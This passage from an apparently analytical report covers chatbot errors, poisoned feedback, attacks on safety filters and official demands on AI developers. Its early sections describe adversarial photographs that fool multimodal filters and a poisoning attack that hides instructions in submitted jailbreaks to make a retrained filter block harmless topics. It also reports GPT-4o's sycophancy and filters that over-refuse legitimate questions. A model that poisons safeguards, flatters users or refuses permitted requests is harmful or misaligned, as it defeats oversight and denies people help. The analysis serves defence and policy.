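| Queries only | GPT-4o | 12–16% |

In every case the attacker also needed a way to insert text into someone else's requests, for example by tampering with their software. That is much harder than filing a complaint. Two existing defences reduced the attack's success but left the filter catching fewer than 30 per cent of harmful requests and blocking more than 10 per cent of harmless ones.

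Newer filters are still vulnerable. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, made slight changes to harmless photographs and tested them on four filters that check images and text together. An attacker could post such a photograph online and wait for other people to use it, without tampering with their software. When the researchers had full access to the filter, it rejected 76 to 86 per cent of realistic requests that included the altered photographs. Common image processing helped only a little. The best method, simple smoothing, cut the attack's success rate in one test from 78 to 61 per cent.

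However, photographs made to fool one filter fooled the others less than 4 per cent of the time. Keeping a filter's parameters secret therefore gives considerable protection against this method, though it also makes it harder for outside researchers to check the filter for mistakes. Filters that reason at length before deciding have another weakness. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes how outsiders can tie them up and delay everyone's requests.

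### Poisoning a filter through its own updates

Secrecy helps less if the attacker can influence what the filter learns. Some developers retrain their filters whenever someone finds a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. In a system called Rapid Response, a language model writes variations on each new jailbreak, and the filter learns to block them all. This lets a developer react quickly to a few examples, but the model also writes variations on any false ones.

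Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, showed how an attacker could exploit this. They submitted real jailbreaks containing hidden instructions that made the language model write harmless questions instead of variations on the jailbreaks. The filter then learned to treat those questions as dangerous. Eighteen submissions were enough to poison 1 per cent of the 6,000 training examples.

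The retrained filter, based on Llama Guard 4, blocked 98 per cent of harmless questions about professional law. Across five targeted subjects it blocked an average of 78 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent in other subjects. In one test that targeted the name ChatGPT, the filter blocked 95 per cent of harmless questions that mentioned it and fewer than 12 per cent of those that mentioned rival chatbots. A business could use the same method against a competitor, and the maker of the magnesium tablets could use it against the chemist who criticised them.

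Huang and colleagues ran these tests on their own copy of the system, and the results do not show how many poisoned submissions would survive a company's checks. Anthropic uses Rapid Response in some of its safeguards. Before publishing, the researchers told the developers they thought might be affected.

### Using complaints as leads

The safest way to use a complaint in training is to treat it as a reason to investigate. In the case of the magnesium tablets, the developer would base the training example on the laboratory's result, so the example would be the same whether one person or 400 had complained.

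This takes much more work than feeding ratings directly into training. A developer with millions of ratings can investigate only a small share of them, so some genuine errors will go uncorrected for a long time. The developer could reduce the work by letting ratings influence matters of taste, such as length and layout, and requiring evidence before training changes a factual claim. But taste and fact sometimes overlap. GPT-4o's flattery looked like a matter of tone, yet it also led the model to endorse users' mistaken doubts.

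For filters, a person can check that each reported jailbreak is dangerous and then read a sample of the variations before training begins. The second check matters because Huang and colleagues submitted real jailbreaks, and the false examples appeared only in the variations. Reading the variations slows down a system designed for speed, and people can misuse a new jailbreak until the filter is updated.

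### Limits and suspicious batches

Limiting how many ratings from one account can enter training makes a lone attacker's work harder. The MIT study found a measurable effect from 100 poisoned examples. If a developer used at most two ratings per account on any subject, an attacker would need 50 accounts to supply 100. Like a limit on complaints, this would do little against an organised campaign such as the 400 magnesium letters, and it would reduce the influence of people who report often and accurately.

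Per-account limits also conflict with privacy. A developer that separates feedback from users' IDs, as Anthropic does, has to apply its limit before separating them, or keep a coded label that shows which ratings came from the same account.

A developer can also hold back a suspicious batch of feedback, such as hundreds of upvotes from new accounts for the same unusual claim in one afternoon. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists such screening among the defences against poisoned data, along with training methods that limit the influence of bad examples and tests of the finished model against a small set of clean data.

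Screening misses some poisoned submissions and holds back some clean ones. When Huang and colleagues had a language model check submissions to the filter's training system, it missed 10.3 per cent of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the clean ones. If 20 out of 1,000 submissions were poisoned, a screen with those error rates would catch about 18 of them and also hold back about 37 clean ones. About two-thirds of the submissions held back would therefore be clean.

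At the same error rates, an attacker who needed 18 poisoned submissions to get through would have to send about 175, which should attract attention. In the one case they tried, the researchers got better results by replacing the model that wrote the variations with one trained to ignore hidden instructions. The share of harmless law questions that the filter blocked fell from 98 per cent to zero. They warn that a more adaptive attacker might still get past this defence.

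A sudden batch of complaints may also mean that the chatbot has started to give dangerous advice, so the developer should hold the batch out of training but send it to investigators immediately. If the developer can't tell whether the complaints are honest, it can train one copy of the model with the batch and one without, and see which answers differ. This requires an extra training run, which is practical for a small update but not for a large one.

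### Comparing answers before and after an update

Before releasing an update, the developer can put the same factual questions to the old and new versions and have a person check every answer that changed. General tests of ability are not enough, because the poisoned models in the MIT study accepted the planted falsehoods but scored about the same as before on a broad test of knowledge. The questions should therefore focus on subjects that received unusual amounts of feedback, and should include both open and multiple-choice formats, which can give very different results.

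Large changes are easier to detect than small ones. A rise in false answers from 5 to 51 per cent would be obvious after 100 runs on each version. For a four in five chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent, the developer would need to run every question about 2,300 times on each version. That is practical for a list of drug doses but not for every fact a chatbot might state.

Some changes will be improvements, and others will reflect new events, so people have to judge them against sources and have the authority to stop a release. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when trial users like the new model. The developer should also keep the old version available, because tests will sometimes miss a problem. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o, but it reduced some of the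 harm sooner by changing the model's standing instructions.

### Testing filters on harmless requests

Developers have to measure how many harmless requests a filter blocks as well as how many harmful ones. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) combines the two in a simple measure:

discrimination = share of harmful requests blocked − share of harmless requests blocked

A filter that blocks everything scores zero, as does one that blocks nothing. One filter in the study scored 87 points when tested with ordinary harmless requests, but only 22 when the harmless requests were chosen to resemble dangerous ones. A developer that used only the ordinary requests would overlook the filter's effect on people with legitimate questions about poisons, weapons or crime.

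An average can also hide an attack on one subject. Suppose a filter normally blocks 0.5 per cent of harmless requests, and a poisoned update makes it block every question about magnesium supplements. If those questions make up one in 1,000 test requests, the overall rate rises only to 0.6 per cent. The developer should report the rate separately for each subject, and for each person and company named in recent complaints.

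Test requests may also differ from real ones, so it helps to monitor the filter in use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports how often several filters refused real requests in their first week of operation. A sudden rise in refusals on one subject would be a useful warning, but the refusal rate alone cannot show whether the filter was wrong. Someone has to read a sample of the blocked requests. These may include users' medical or legal problems, so the developer should remove identifying details first.

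Developers can reduce false alarms by making the filter less sensitive, but it will then miss more harmful requests. An attacker who provokes many false alarms may be hoping for this. If a poisoned update caused the problem, the developer should restore the previous filter and remove the false examples before retraining. The restored filter won't recognise the newest jailbreaks, so the developer may have to block those individually in the meantime.

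## Responding when officials call an output deceptive

A public official can put pressure on a developer with a single demand backed by legal powers, which can take up months of lawyers' time even if the disputed answer was true. But officials also use those powers on behalf of people who could never investigate a developer themselves, such as parents who believe a chatbot harmed their child. A developer should therefore check an official's allegation as carefully as anyone else's, without assuming it is true because an official made it.

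### The Missouri letters

In July 2025, Bailey wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' responses to one request: "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." According to the Missouri Attorney General's press release, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini all put Donald Trump last. Bailey said this ignored Trump's pro-Israel policies, including moving the American embassy to Jerusalem. He also called the answer from Microsoft's Copilot misleading, but did not claim it ranked Trump last.

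The letters relied on the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, a state consumer protection law. Bailey argued that the companies advertised their chatbots as neutral while possibly training them to distort history. He also suggested that the companies could lose a federal protection for platforms that host other people's content, because a chatbot writes its own. Whether that protection applies has nothing to do with where a chatbot ranks Trump, but raising the issue gave the companies more to lose.

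Bailey wanted to know whether the companies' algorithms treat political viewpoints differently. He also demanded all internal records on how they select, curate or censor inputs. Platformer pointed out that the wording could cover almost every document about training a language model.

A ranking like this depends on the criteria. Trump might come first for someone who cares most about policy towards Israel and last for someone who cares most about how presidents respond to extremists at home. The agreement between three chatbots needs an explanation, because all three would put Trump last only 1 time in 125 if each chose at random. Companies train their models on much of the same public writing, so the models could agree without anyone having told them to.

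Bailey also objected to Gemini's answers about the founding of the United States, including answers about dates. A wrong date would have been a much stronger basis for a complaint, but he gave no example in the press release.

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that the fraud theory was "performatively ridiculous". Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said Bailey's power to enforce consumer law did not let him threaten an investigation to change how chatbots rank Trump. Platformer's columnist agrees with them and discloses having a partner who works at Anthropic, a competitor that Bailey's letters did not target.

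The main precedent is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused a New York regulator of pressing insurance companies to stop serving it because of its politics. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA had plausibly alleged coercion. Platformer describes the ruling as a finding that New York acted improperly, but the case was still at too early a stage for the court to decide that. The ruling still supports Lakier's point that officials may not use a lawful power as a threat to suppress speech they could not ban directly.

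Whether Bailey's letters crossed that line is less certain than his critics suggest. He threatened legal consequences over political speech, but he formally demanded records, which attorneys general often request before deciding whether to sue.

Sending a demand letter does not put its legal theory before a judge, and these letters may have had other purposes. Douek observed that winning in court is often not the main aim, since the records might contain emails that embarrass a company. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment to Platformer or did not reply, and at that point no leader of a major AI company had publicly defended the right to produce such a ranking. Bailey has since left office, and his successor, Catherine Hanaway, keeps the press release in an archive of his releases.

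### The FTC's proposed policy on steering

A year later, the FTC proposed a similar theory for the whole country. President Trump had told it to do so in a December 2025 executive order. The order called for an explanation of how federal law would override state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The agency missed its March deadline by almost four months (Tech Policy Press, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The FTC (2026) announced the proposal on July 1, after a 2–0 vote, and accepted comments until July 31.

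The FTC's argument has three steps:

1. AI companies tell customers, directly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best output they can.
2. Customers therefore reasonably expect answers that serve their own requests and are free of hidden ideological aims.
3. A company that deliberately steers answers towards an aim that users neither requested nor expect, without telling them, is likely to deceive them.

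The FTC gives the example of a company that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) lists another FTC example, a company that changes outputs under political or public pressure. By that reasoning, a developer that quietly moved Trump up its ranking to satisfy Bailey could be deceiving its users.

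The FTC does not object to hallucinations, which are false statements caused by a model's technical limits, but it may act against a company that misrepresents how often they happen. The proposal would therefore do little to help Wolf River or Holmen, since nobody has shown that a developer steered its system towards the false claims about them.

A developer can avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently and persistently enough to change what users expect.

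The FTC also argues that a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems gives developers an incentive to alter their systems' outputs and hide the changes. In its view, obeying a state law does not excuse deception, and federal law overrides a state law that requires a company to deceive. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported that this theory could apply to companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminating against particular groups.

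At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. Even a final version would not be binding law, and the FTC would still have to prove deception in each case. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency can give.

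### The case for acting on hidden steering

Suppose the maker of the magnesium tablets secretly pays a developer to have its chatbot recommend them. Every sentence in the chatbot's answers may be true, but customers would trust the recommendation less if they knew about the payment. A user cannot tell from one answer that somebody paid for it. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) opposes the FTC's proposal but accepts that hidden advertising of this kind may be deceptive.

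A hidden political aim can also mislead people. If a user asks for the evidence on a proposed tax and the developer has secretly told the chatbot to leave out studies that favour one side, the user does not get what they asked for.

Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, supports this part of the proposal. He agrees that AI products are not exempt from deception law and that a company's motive is no excuse. He also wants the FTC to keep and expand its distinction between deliberate steering and honest error. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the think tank FDD, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people now rely on them for financial, legal and medical help.

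Some of the best evidence that steering happens comes from opponents of the proposal. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by those two groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes how Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. After another update, it praised Musk in unrealistic terms. The three groups believe people at the company altered Grok's behaviour, and they complain that the FTC never investigated.

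If they are right, the problem is real even though the FTC has documented it poorly. Fentonmiller (2026) objects in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* that the agency did not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. Sayyed similarly complains that the FTC's main evidence of secret distortion is one news report about an employee's remarks.

### Every model reflects choices

A language model is a poor assistant after only its first stage of training. Developers train it further to answer questions, take turns and stop at a sensible point, partly by asking people which answers they prefer. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that every stage involves judgement, so the FTC has no unaltered model to use as a standard. A Lawfare article reaches the same conclusion about general-purpose models, but predicts that regulators will have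 more success with specific applications.

This is a strong objection to any demand for a neutral chatbot. It is weak when the complaint concerns a particular hidden instruction, because an investigator can run the same model with and without the instruction, and nobody needs to decide what a neutral rate would be. If a chatbot recommends the magnesium tablets in 60 per cent of relevant answers with a paid instruction and in 15 per cent without it, the instruction has added 45 percentage points.

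Steering through training is harder to isolate because the investigator would need a second version of the model trained without the suspect examples, which is usually too expensive for a large model. The developer's internal documents may then be the best evidence, so an official can have a good reason to ask for some of them.

### What counts as accurate

There is no test for the accuracy of advice about a marriage, as there is for the amount of magnesium in a tablet. Sayyed points out that many requests to chatbots have no single best answer, and that the FTC's 1983 statement generally exempts subjective claims and honestly stated opinions. He would limit the policy to what an investigator can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named.

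His limit would exclude the presidential ranking, but it need not protect the developer that hid studies about the tax. An investigator can establish whether the developer told the chatbot to leave studies out, and whether it told users that the chatbot would summarise all the evidence. Proving that the summary was unbalanced, however, would require taking a view on the tax.

The FTC concedes that AI systems pursue several aims at once and that users often expect this. It also admits in a footnote that the exact line for what counts as bias "may be difficult to draw". A developer that balances accuracy against safety and tone therefore can't tell in advance which aims the agency will object to.

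The FTC's evidence about what users expect is thin. Anthropic found that 8.7 per cent of users check facts and claims that matter in their conversations with Claude. Citing a Forbes article on this finding, the FTC said that consumers accept answers without further checking more than 90 per cent of the time, and concluded that they trust the system to serve their objectives. Szóka and colleagues reply that users may simply be busy or lazy. The FTC could run a survey to find out who is right. It could show one group a developer's marketing and a control group a plain description of the product, then ask both what they think the company trains its model to do.

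### Who judges the truth

An agency that punishes inaccurate answers has to decide which answers are accurate. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation doubt that this administration can do so neutrally. Its nominee for director of national intelligence would not tell a senator who won the 2020 election. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 primary studies and five meta-analyses and found that vaccines do not cause autism, but the administration's public health agency rejects that statement. The groups say they would equally oppose a future commission that used the same power to punish answers about climate science.

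The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which concerned state control of social media feeds, gives AI developers legal support. The court said correcting a perceived bias in private speech is not the government's business. It did not decide how far the Constitution protects the design of AI models, so the FTC can still argue that it is regulating marketing.

The FTC has to judge some facts. It has acted against companies over claims that their AI could detect weapons or replace a lawyer, and even its critics approve of those cases. Szóka and colleagues describe a case about a diabetes book in which a federal court found a workable boundary. The court declined to judge whether the book's medical advice worked, but it found two misrepresentations in the advertising, which claimed that the book's programme had nothing to do with changing one's diet and that science had proved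 it could reverse diabetes in 28 days.

The same boundary would let the FTC test a developer's claim that its chatbot consults medical journals, but not decide which president has the best record on antisemitism.

Sayyed also objects that the FTC applies its principle selectively. Its examples of improper aims are all left-wing, while it exempts refusals to produce legally unprotected content and limits for cybersecurity. Those exemptions may be sensible, but a user who runs into an undisclosed safety refusal also fails to get what they asked for. He would apply one test to every hidden aim, whatever its politics.

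### The complaint about "Fair and Balanced"

In 2004, the progressive group MoveOn.org asked the FTC to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced". FTC chairman Timothy Muris declined, saying there was no way to evaluate the petition "without evaluating the content of the news at issue". Szóka and colleagues argue that the same reasoning covers AI slogans, which tend to be vaguer than older ones. The 1922 *Encyclopedia Americana* promised accuracy, fairness and freedom from political prejudice, yet the FTC has generally acted against encyclopedia publishers only over how they sold their books.

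Muris was a Republican, and his refusal helped a conservative network, so by itself it is weak evidence that the rule is impartial. Better evidence comes from 2020, when Republican lawmakers wanted the FTC to act against supposed censorship by technology platforms. Joe Simons, the FTC's Republican chairman, replied that the agency's authority covered commercial speech, "not political content curation".

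The comparison with Fox is imperfect because critics could watch the same broadcasts as everyone else. A chatbot gives each user a private answer, which makes hidden steering harder to notice. Szóka and colleagues say that users can compare several chatbots, but most people will do this only if they already suspect something. This difference is a good reason to make developers disclose more about their systems, but it doesn't solve Muris's problem, because the FTC would still have to evaluate the content of a chatbot's answers to decide whether they were balanced.

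### Whether disclosure solves the problem

Under the FTC's proposal, a developer might have to tell users that its system is not "designed to give the best answer possible". Most developers would consider such a notice false, since they make their editorial choices to improve the answers. Critics say the notice would also force companies to take the government's side in a political argument, which the First Amendment generally forbids. The ACLU's *AI Policy Statement* (2026) objects that the open-ended standard would give the FTC considerable discretion to police editorial decisions.

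Factual disclosures avoid much of this difficulty. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation suggest the government might lawfully require developers to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions they give a chatbot before a user types anything. In a 2026 study they cite, 89 per cent of participants supported some transparency of this kind.

If the developer in the earlier example had to publish its instruction to recommend the magnesium tablets, journalists and rival companies could find it, even if few ordinary users read it. But a published prompt would not reveal steering that a developer built in through training. Publishing some safety instructions would also help people get around them, so a developer should be able to show those to an independent examiner instead.

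### The claim about Colorado's law

The argument about Colorado is probably the weakest part of the proposal. The state revised its law in May 2026, before the FTC published anything. As Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation describe it, the new version takes effect in January 2027 and covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and lending. Developers must supply documentation, and businesses that use the tools must notify the people affected. Developers can be liable for discrimination only in uses they intended, advertised or otherwise supported. The law does not cover a chatbot that nobody intends for such decisions, so it would not cover that chatbot's ranking of presidents.

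The ACLU adds that refusing someone a job because of their race is conduct, even when software makes the decision, so a ban on it does not censor a true statement. Preventing discrimination can also make a system more accurate. A LinkedIn algorithm once promoted men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively, though this did not make them better qualified.

A developer that adjusts a hiring tool to comply with Colorado's law can tell its customers so. Sayyed concludes that it could then obey both the state and the FTC. The agency might answer that state laws still make hidden distortion more likely, and Arnold & Porter expect it to consider that argument. But a non-binding statement is a poor basis for overriding a state law. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out an order against the internet provider Comcast because the FCC had based it on a policy statement without adequate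 authority from Congress.

Some people who dislike state AI laws also oppose the FTC's solution. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) warn in *Public Comment re* that replacing many regulators with one solves nothing if the result still burdens expression.

### Official action over injuries to users

Attorneys general of both parties have also acted over answers that may injure people. The December 2025 letter about delusional and sycophantic outputs came from 40 states. Neither party holds that many attorney general offices, so both must have taken part.

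The letter concerns two faults. If a chatbot agrees with a frightened user that the neighbours are poisoning the water, an investigator can test the water. Sycophancy is harder to judge, because people disagree about when encouragement becomes harmful flattery. But OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, which shows that a developer can recognise a serious case without instructions from the government.

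Such action can still lead to excessive remedies. Attorneys general could reasonably ask developers to protect children who talk to a chatbot about suicide. But if a developer responded by making the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all, it would also turn away adults looking for help and relatives who want to know the warning signs.

### Four questions about an official's demand

Four questions help to show whether an official is protecting the public or applying political pressure. Does the official identify a checkable false claim? Has the claim harmed anyone, or is it likely to? Is the remedy limited to the problem? Would the official still act if the politics were reversed? The table applies these questions to the main cases and to two from earlier sections.

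| Case | Checkable false claim | Injury | Limited remedy | Same action if politics reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri letters | Not the ranking | None identified | No, very broad demand for records | Doubtful |
| FTC proposal | Only if a company made a specific promise | None identified | Unclear, because the disclosure standard is open-ended | Doubtful, given its examples |
| Letter from 40 states | Yes for many delusions, less often for flattery | Likely in serious cases | Depends on the case | Yes, both parties took part |
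| Senator Blackburn's letter to Google | Yes | To her reputation | Less clear for her wider claim of bias | Unclear |
| Holmen's complaint, now with the Irish regulator | Yes | To his reputation | Mostly, though adjusting the model could affect other answers | Yes, as it has no political side |

The Fox News petition failed on the first question, which was essentially why Muris turned it down.

The fourth question is the hardest because it concerns something that did not happen, but an official's other decisions can help answer it. In the same week as Bailey's letters, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and advocated violence, but Bailey had not written to xAI by the time Platformer published its article. He had also helped lead a lawsuit that accused the Biden administration of pressuring social networks to remove posts. The Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they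 had not shown the kind of injury that would let them sue.

Evidence of favouritism needs checking too. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation note that xAI won a defence contract worth up to $200 million soon after the MechaHitler episode. That alone doesn't show that the government favoured Musk's company, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic won contracts with the same ceiling, according to Platformer. The lack of an FTC investigation into Grok is somewhat better evidence, though the agency may have had other reasons for not investigating.

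The same questions apply when the officials are Democrats. *NRA v. Vullo* involved a regulator in a Democratic state administration and a largely conservative group. If a Democratic attorney general demanded all of a developer's training records because three chatbots had ranked Joe Biden last on inflation, the demand would fail for the same reasons as Bailey's.

A partisan official can still be right about a fact. If Bailey had shown that Gemini gave the wrong date for the Declaration of Independence, Google should have corrected it, whatever his reasons for asking. Doubts about motive justify examining the remedy more closely, but they don't justify leaving the claim unchecked.

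The second question shouldn't require that an injury has already happened. A drug regulator that notices a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose should not have to wait until a patient is hurt. A developer should send such warnings quickly to someone who can act on them, because the regulator has relevant expertise and the claim is easy to check.

### What a developer should do with a demand

The developer should first ask which law the official relies on, whether that law requires a reply, and which output is in dispute. A polite request can look like a compulsory demand, and a company that confuses them may hand over records it could have kept private, or break the law by ignoring an order. Bailey's letters identified a statute and a prompt, so the companies had enough to begin checking.

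As with any serious complaint, the developer should preserve the relevant records, including internal messages about the answer, which may clear the developer. But it shouldn't keep every user's conversations indefinitely for one inquiry, since most are unrelated.

The developer should next answer the factual claim. For the presidential ranking, it could run Bailey's prompt 1,000 times, along with neutral versions such as a request to compare the presidents' records on antisemitism. It could then report how often each president came last and what reasons the chatbot gave. It should also say whether it had given the chatbot any instructions about Trump or the other presidents.

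An official's complaint might reveal a real fault. For example, a chatbot that ranks five presidents without explaining its criteria presents its judgement with too much confidence. The developer could have it state the criteria and mention the main disagreements, then test the change on questions that are awkward for each party. A useful rule is to make only changes that the developer would have made if an ordinary user had sent the same evidence. The developer should record that evidence and announce any significant change, so that users don't mistake a political concession for an improvement.

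The developer should publish the demand and its reply where the law allows it. Outsiders can then compare how officials treat different companies, and a company will find it harder to make a quiet deal. But publication can also spread a false accusation or disrupt a genuine criminal investigation, so the developer may have to remove names or wait. It can usually still publish a yearly count of how many demands each office made and how many led to a change.

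If a demand is too broad, the developer can supply the records about the disputed answer, refuse the rest, and ask a court to narrow the request. The developer may also be able to challenge informal threats. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation cite *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which the Supreme Court found that a state commission could suppress speech through intimidation even though its decisions were not binding.

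Legal rights help only if companies use them. Douek told Platformer that the law makes little difference when companies have political reasons to give in. Large developers can afford to resist, but they risk losing contracts and regulatory approvals. A small developer may not be able to pay for even the first month of a lawsuit. Trade associations and civil liberties groups could share the cost of a test case. An independent complaints body could also publish its own finding on the disputed answer, which a small developer could send to an attorney general instead of relying on its own assurance.

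## Deciding appeals, penalising abuse and measuring errors

An independent finding helps a small developer only if people trust the body that made it. Anyone who keeps losing complaints also has a reason to try to change who decides them, because a sympathetic judge can affect every later case.

### How people could capture a deciding body

Evans and colleagues describe how political interests could take over a body that judges whether AI statements are true. Whoever controls appointments picks sympathetic judges, human or AI, who make politicised rulings that later judges follow as precedent. The body may also rely on AI systems it has already approved as truthful, which would carry the same errors into new cases.

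Suppose a trade association for supplement makers gets two of its consultants appointed to a new complaints body. They rule that a manufacturer's own test of its tablets outweighs an independent laboratory's. Ten years later both consultants have left, but honest reviewers still apply the ruling because they want to treat similar cases the same way.

Evans and colleagues therefore want such a body to base its judgements on outside evidence instead of precedent, and to revise them as new evidence appears. They would also let AI systems disagree with it. A system could warn users that the official judges would probably call its next statement false, then make the statement anyway so that people can reassess it. They regard a rule that bans an opinion, whatever caveats come with it, as a sign that things are going wrong.

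A body that ignores all its past decisions can easily be stricter with one party's complaints than with another's. It could instead follow precedent on procedure, such as how much evidence a complaint needs, and reopen questions of fact whenever someone produces a better test.

Evans and colleagues also suggest having several bodies, so that no single group controls what counts as true. One might certify systems before release while another judges disputed statements afterwards. But they point out that having more bodies gives a group more chances to capture one.

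The extra bodies help only if several of them have to agree to a removal. Suppose there are five, and a pressure group has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each, independently of the others. The group has a 41 per cent chance of capturing at least one, but less than a 1 per cent chance of capturing three or more. If any one body can order a removal, complainants will go to the captured one, so five bodies are worse than one. Requiring three votes out of five is much safer, but that protection disappears if the same minister appoints all five. Because five reviews cost far more than one, this arrangement makes sense only for the broadest remedies.

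Another option is a decentralised body modelled on Wikipedia, open-source software projects or prediction markets. Evans and colleagues think these might be harder to capture because their many contributors live in different places and are hard to identify. But anonymity makes it harder to notice when an organiser has sent the contributors, as the attacks on Community Notes showed.

### Who should decide

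Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms, users can appeal to the platform itself and then to an independent body. The figures reported under the Act mostly concern posts, product listings and accounts, so they are only a rough guide to how appeals about chatbot answers would go.

A company's own staff can usually decide appeals fastest. In the first half of 2025, the median appeal took two days on Google Maps and less than a day on every other service listed in Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). A developer's staff also have the logs and know the system. But their employer's self-interest may lead them to remove true answers on weak evidence.

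Regulators can demand records, but they act slowly, as Holmen's complaint shows. They also attract political attacks, sometimes from abroad. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a staff report from a Republican-led committee of the US Congress, calls the DSA the culmination of a decade-long European effort to silence political opposition. The report appeared two months after the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, against X. The committee has also subpoenaed OpenAI.

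Independent panels take weeks or months. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives an average of 65 days per decision. The centre, a certified panel that is free for users, checks whether a platform followed its own rules. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, it started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, which is awkward for a body that judges Facebook. The grant has not obviously made it lenient towards Facebook, since it overturned 55 per cent of the Facebook removals it reviewed.

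Courts can force both sides to produce evidence, as the judges in the New York Times case did, but they are slow and expensive. Starbuck waited nine months for a ruling that only allowed his case against Google to continue.

| Decider | Speed | Expertise | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Hours or days | Knows the system and has the logs | High, because its employer wants to avoid lawsuits and political trouble |
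| Regulator | Months or years | Knows the law and can demand records | From its own government and sometimes from others |
| Independent panel | Weeks or months | Can recruit specialists, but may depend on the developer for evidence | From whoever funds or appoints it |
| Court | Months or years | Good at testing evidence, but may need experts to explain the technology | Usually low, though costs favour the richer side |

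The developer's team should make the first decision, because speed matters most at the beginning, when a false answer may be driving away someone's customers. A panel could hear appeals, and the losing side could still go to court. More than one body should appoint the panel's members, and they should serve fixed terms, so that it is harder for one government or company to replace them all after an unwelcome ruling.

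### What reversals on appeal show

Platforms often reverse their decisions on appeal. The European Commission reports in *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) that platforms had reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the DSA's first two years. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard counts 17.7 million full or partial reversals among 45.3 million decided appeals to very large platforms in the second half of 2025, or 39.1 per cent.

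These figures cover only decisions that were appealed, so they do not mean that 30 or 40 per cent of all decisions were wrong. People who think they broke a rule have less reason to appeal, and many people with good cases never do. The rate also depends on what a company counts. According to Google, YouTube reversed its original decision in 56 per cent of the appeals it ruled on in the first half of 2025, excluding appeals about advertisements. Most of those reversals concerned payments to video makers. Maynard gives YouTube's rate for the next six months as 9.6 per cent, on a much larger number of appeals. YouTube's accuracy is unlikely to have changed that much in half a year.

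Independent panels also disagree with platforms more often than not, but their figures need careful reading. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe made these decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
| Disagreed with the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
| Found for the user by default, because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 |

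The centre disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the cases it could review. Counting defaults as errors would raise that to 88 per cent. Maynard's figure of 85.5 per cent for all such bodies in late 2025 probably includes defaults.

A default ruling often achieves little because the centre's decisions are not binding. Most of its default rulings concerned suspended accounts, whose owners wrote in frustration when nothing happened. RTÉ reported that the centre knew of only a "handful of cases" in which platforms had carried out its decisions to remove harmful content. YouTube at first said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to The Sun (Malaysia), though YouTube has since sent it some content for review.

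Google's report shows the same weakness. Outside bodies fully reversed 65 of its decisions in the first half of 2025 and partly reversed one more, and Google implemented none of those rulings. Another 169 disputes ended without a ruling, though Google may have settled some of them.

A panel for AI complaints would therefore need a contract or law that makes its rulings binding. It would also need a rule on default rulings. Ruling for the complainant when the developer withholds a log would give the developer a reason to cooperate next time, but it could also remove a true answer without anyone having checked it. The panel should limit a default remedy to something narrow and temporary, such as a note beside the answer, while it tests the answer.

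### The people who never appeal

On social media, most appeals come from people the platform has acted against. Google Maps, for example, received 2.16 million appeals against action it had taken and only 5,689 from people whose removal requests it had rejected. Shim and Jhaver note that people who report posts often have few or no ways to appeal, and participants in their experiment wanted to be told the outcome promptly.

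With chatbots, the imbalance would probably be the reverse. Complainants know when they have lost, but users rarely learn that a true answer has been removed, so nearly all appeals would ask for more removals. If a panel granted some of them and never heard from those users, its errors would accumulate in favour of removal, even if every member was fair.

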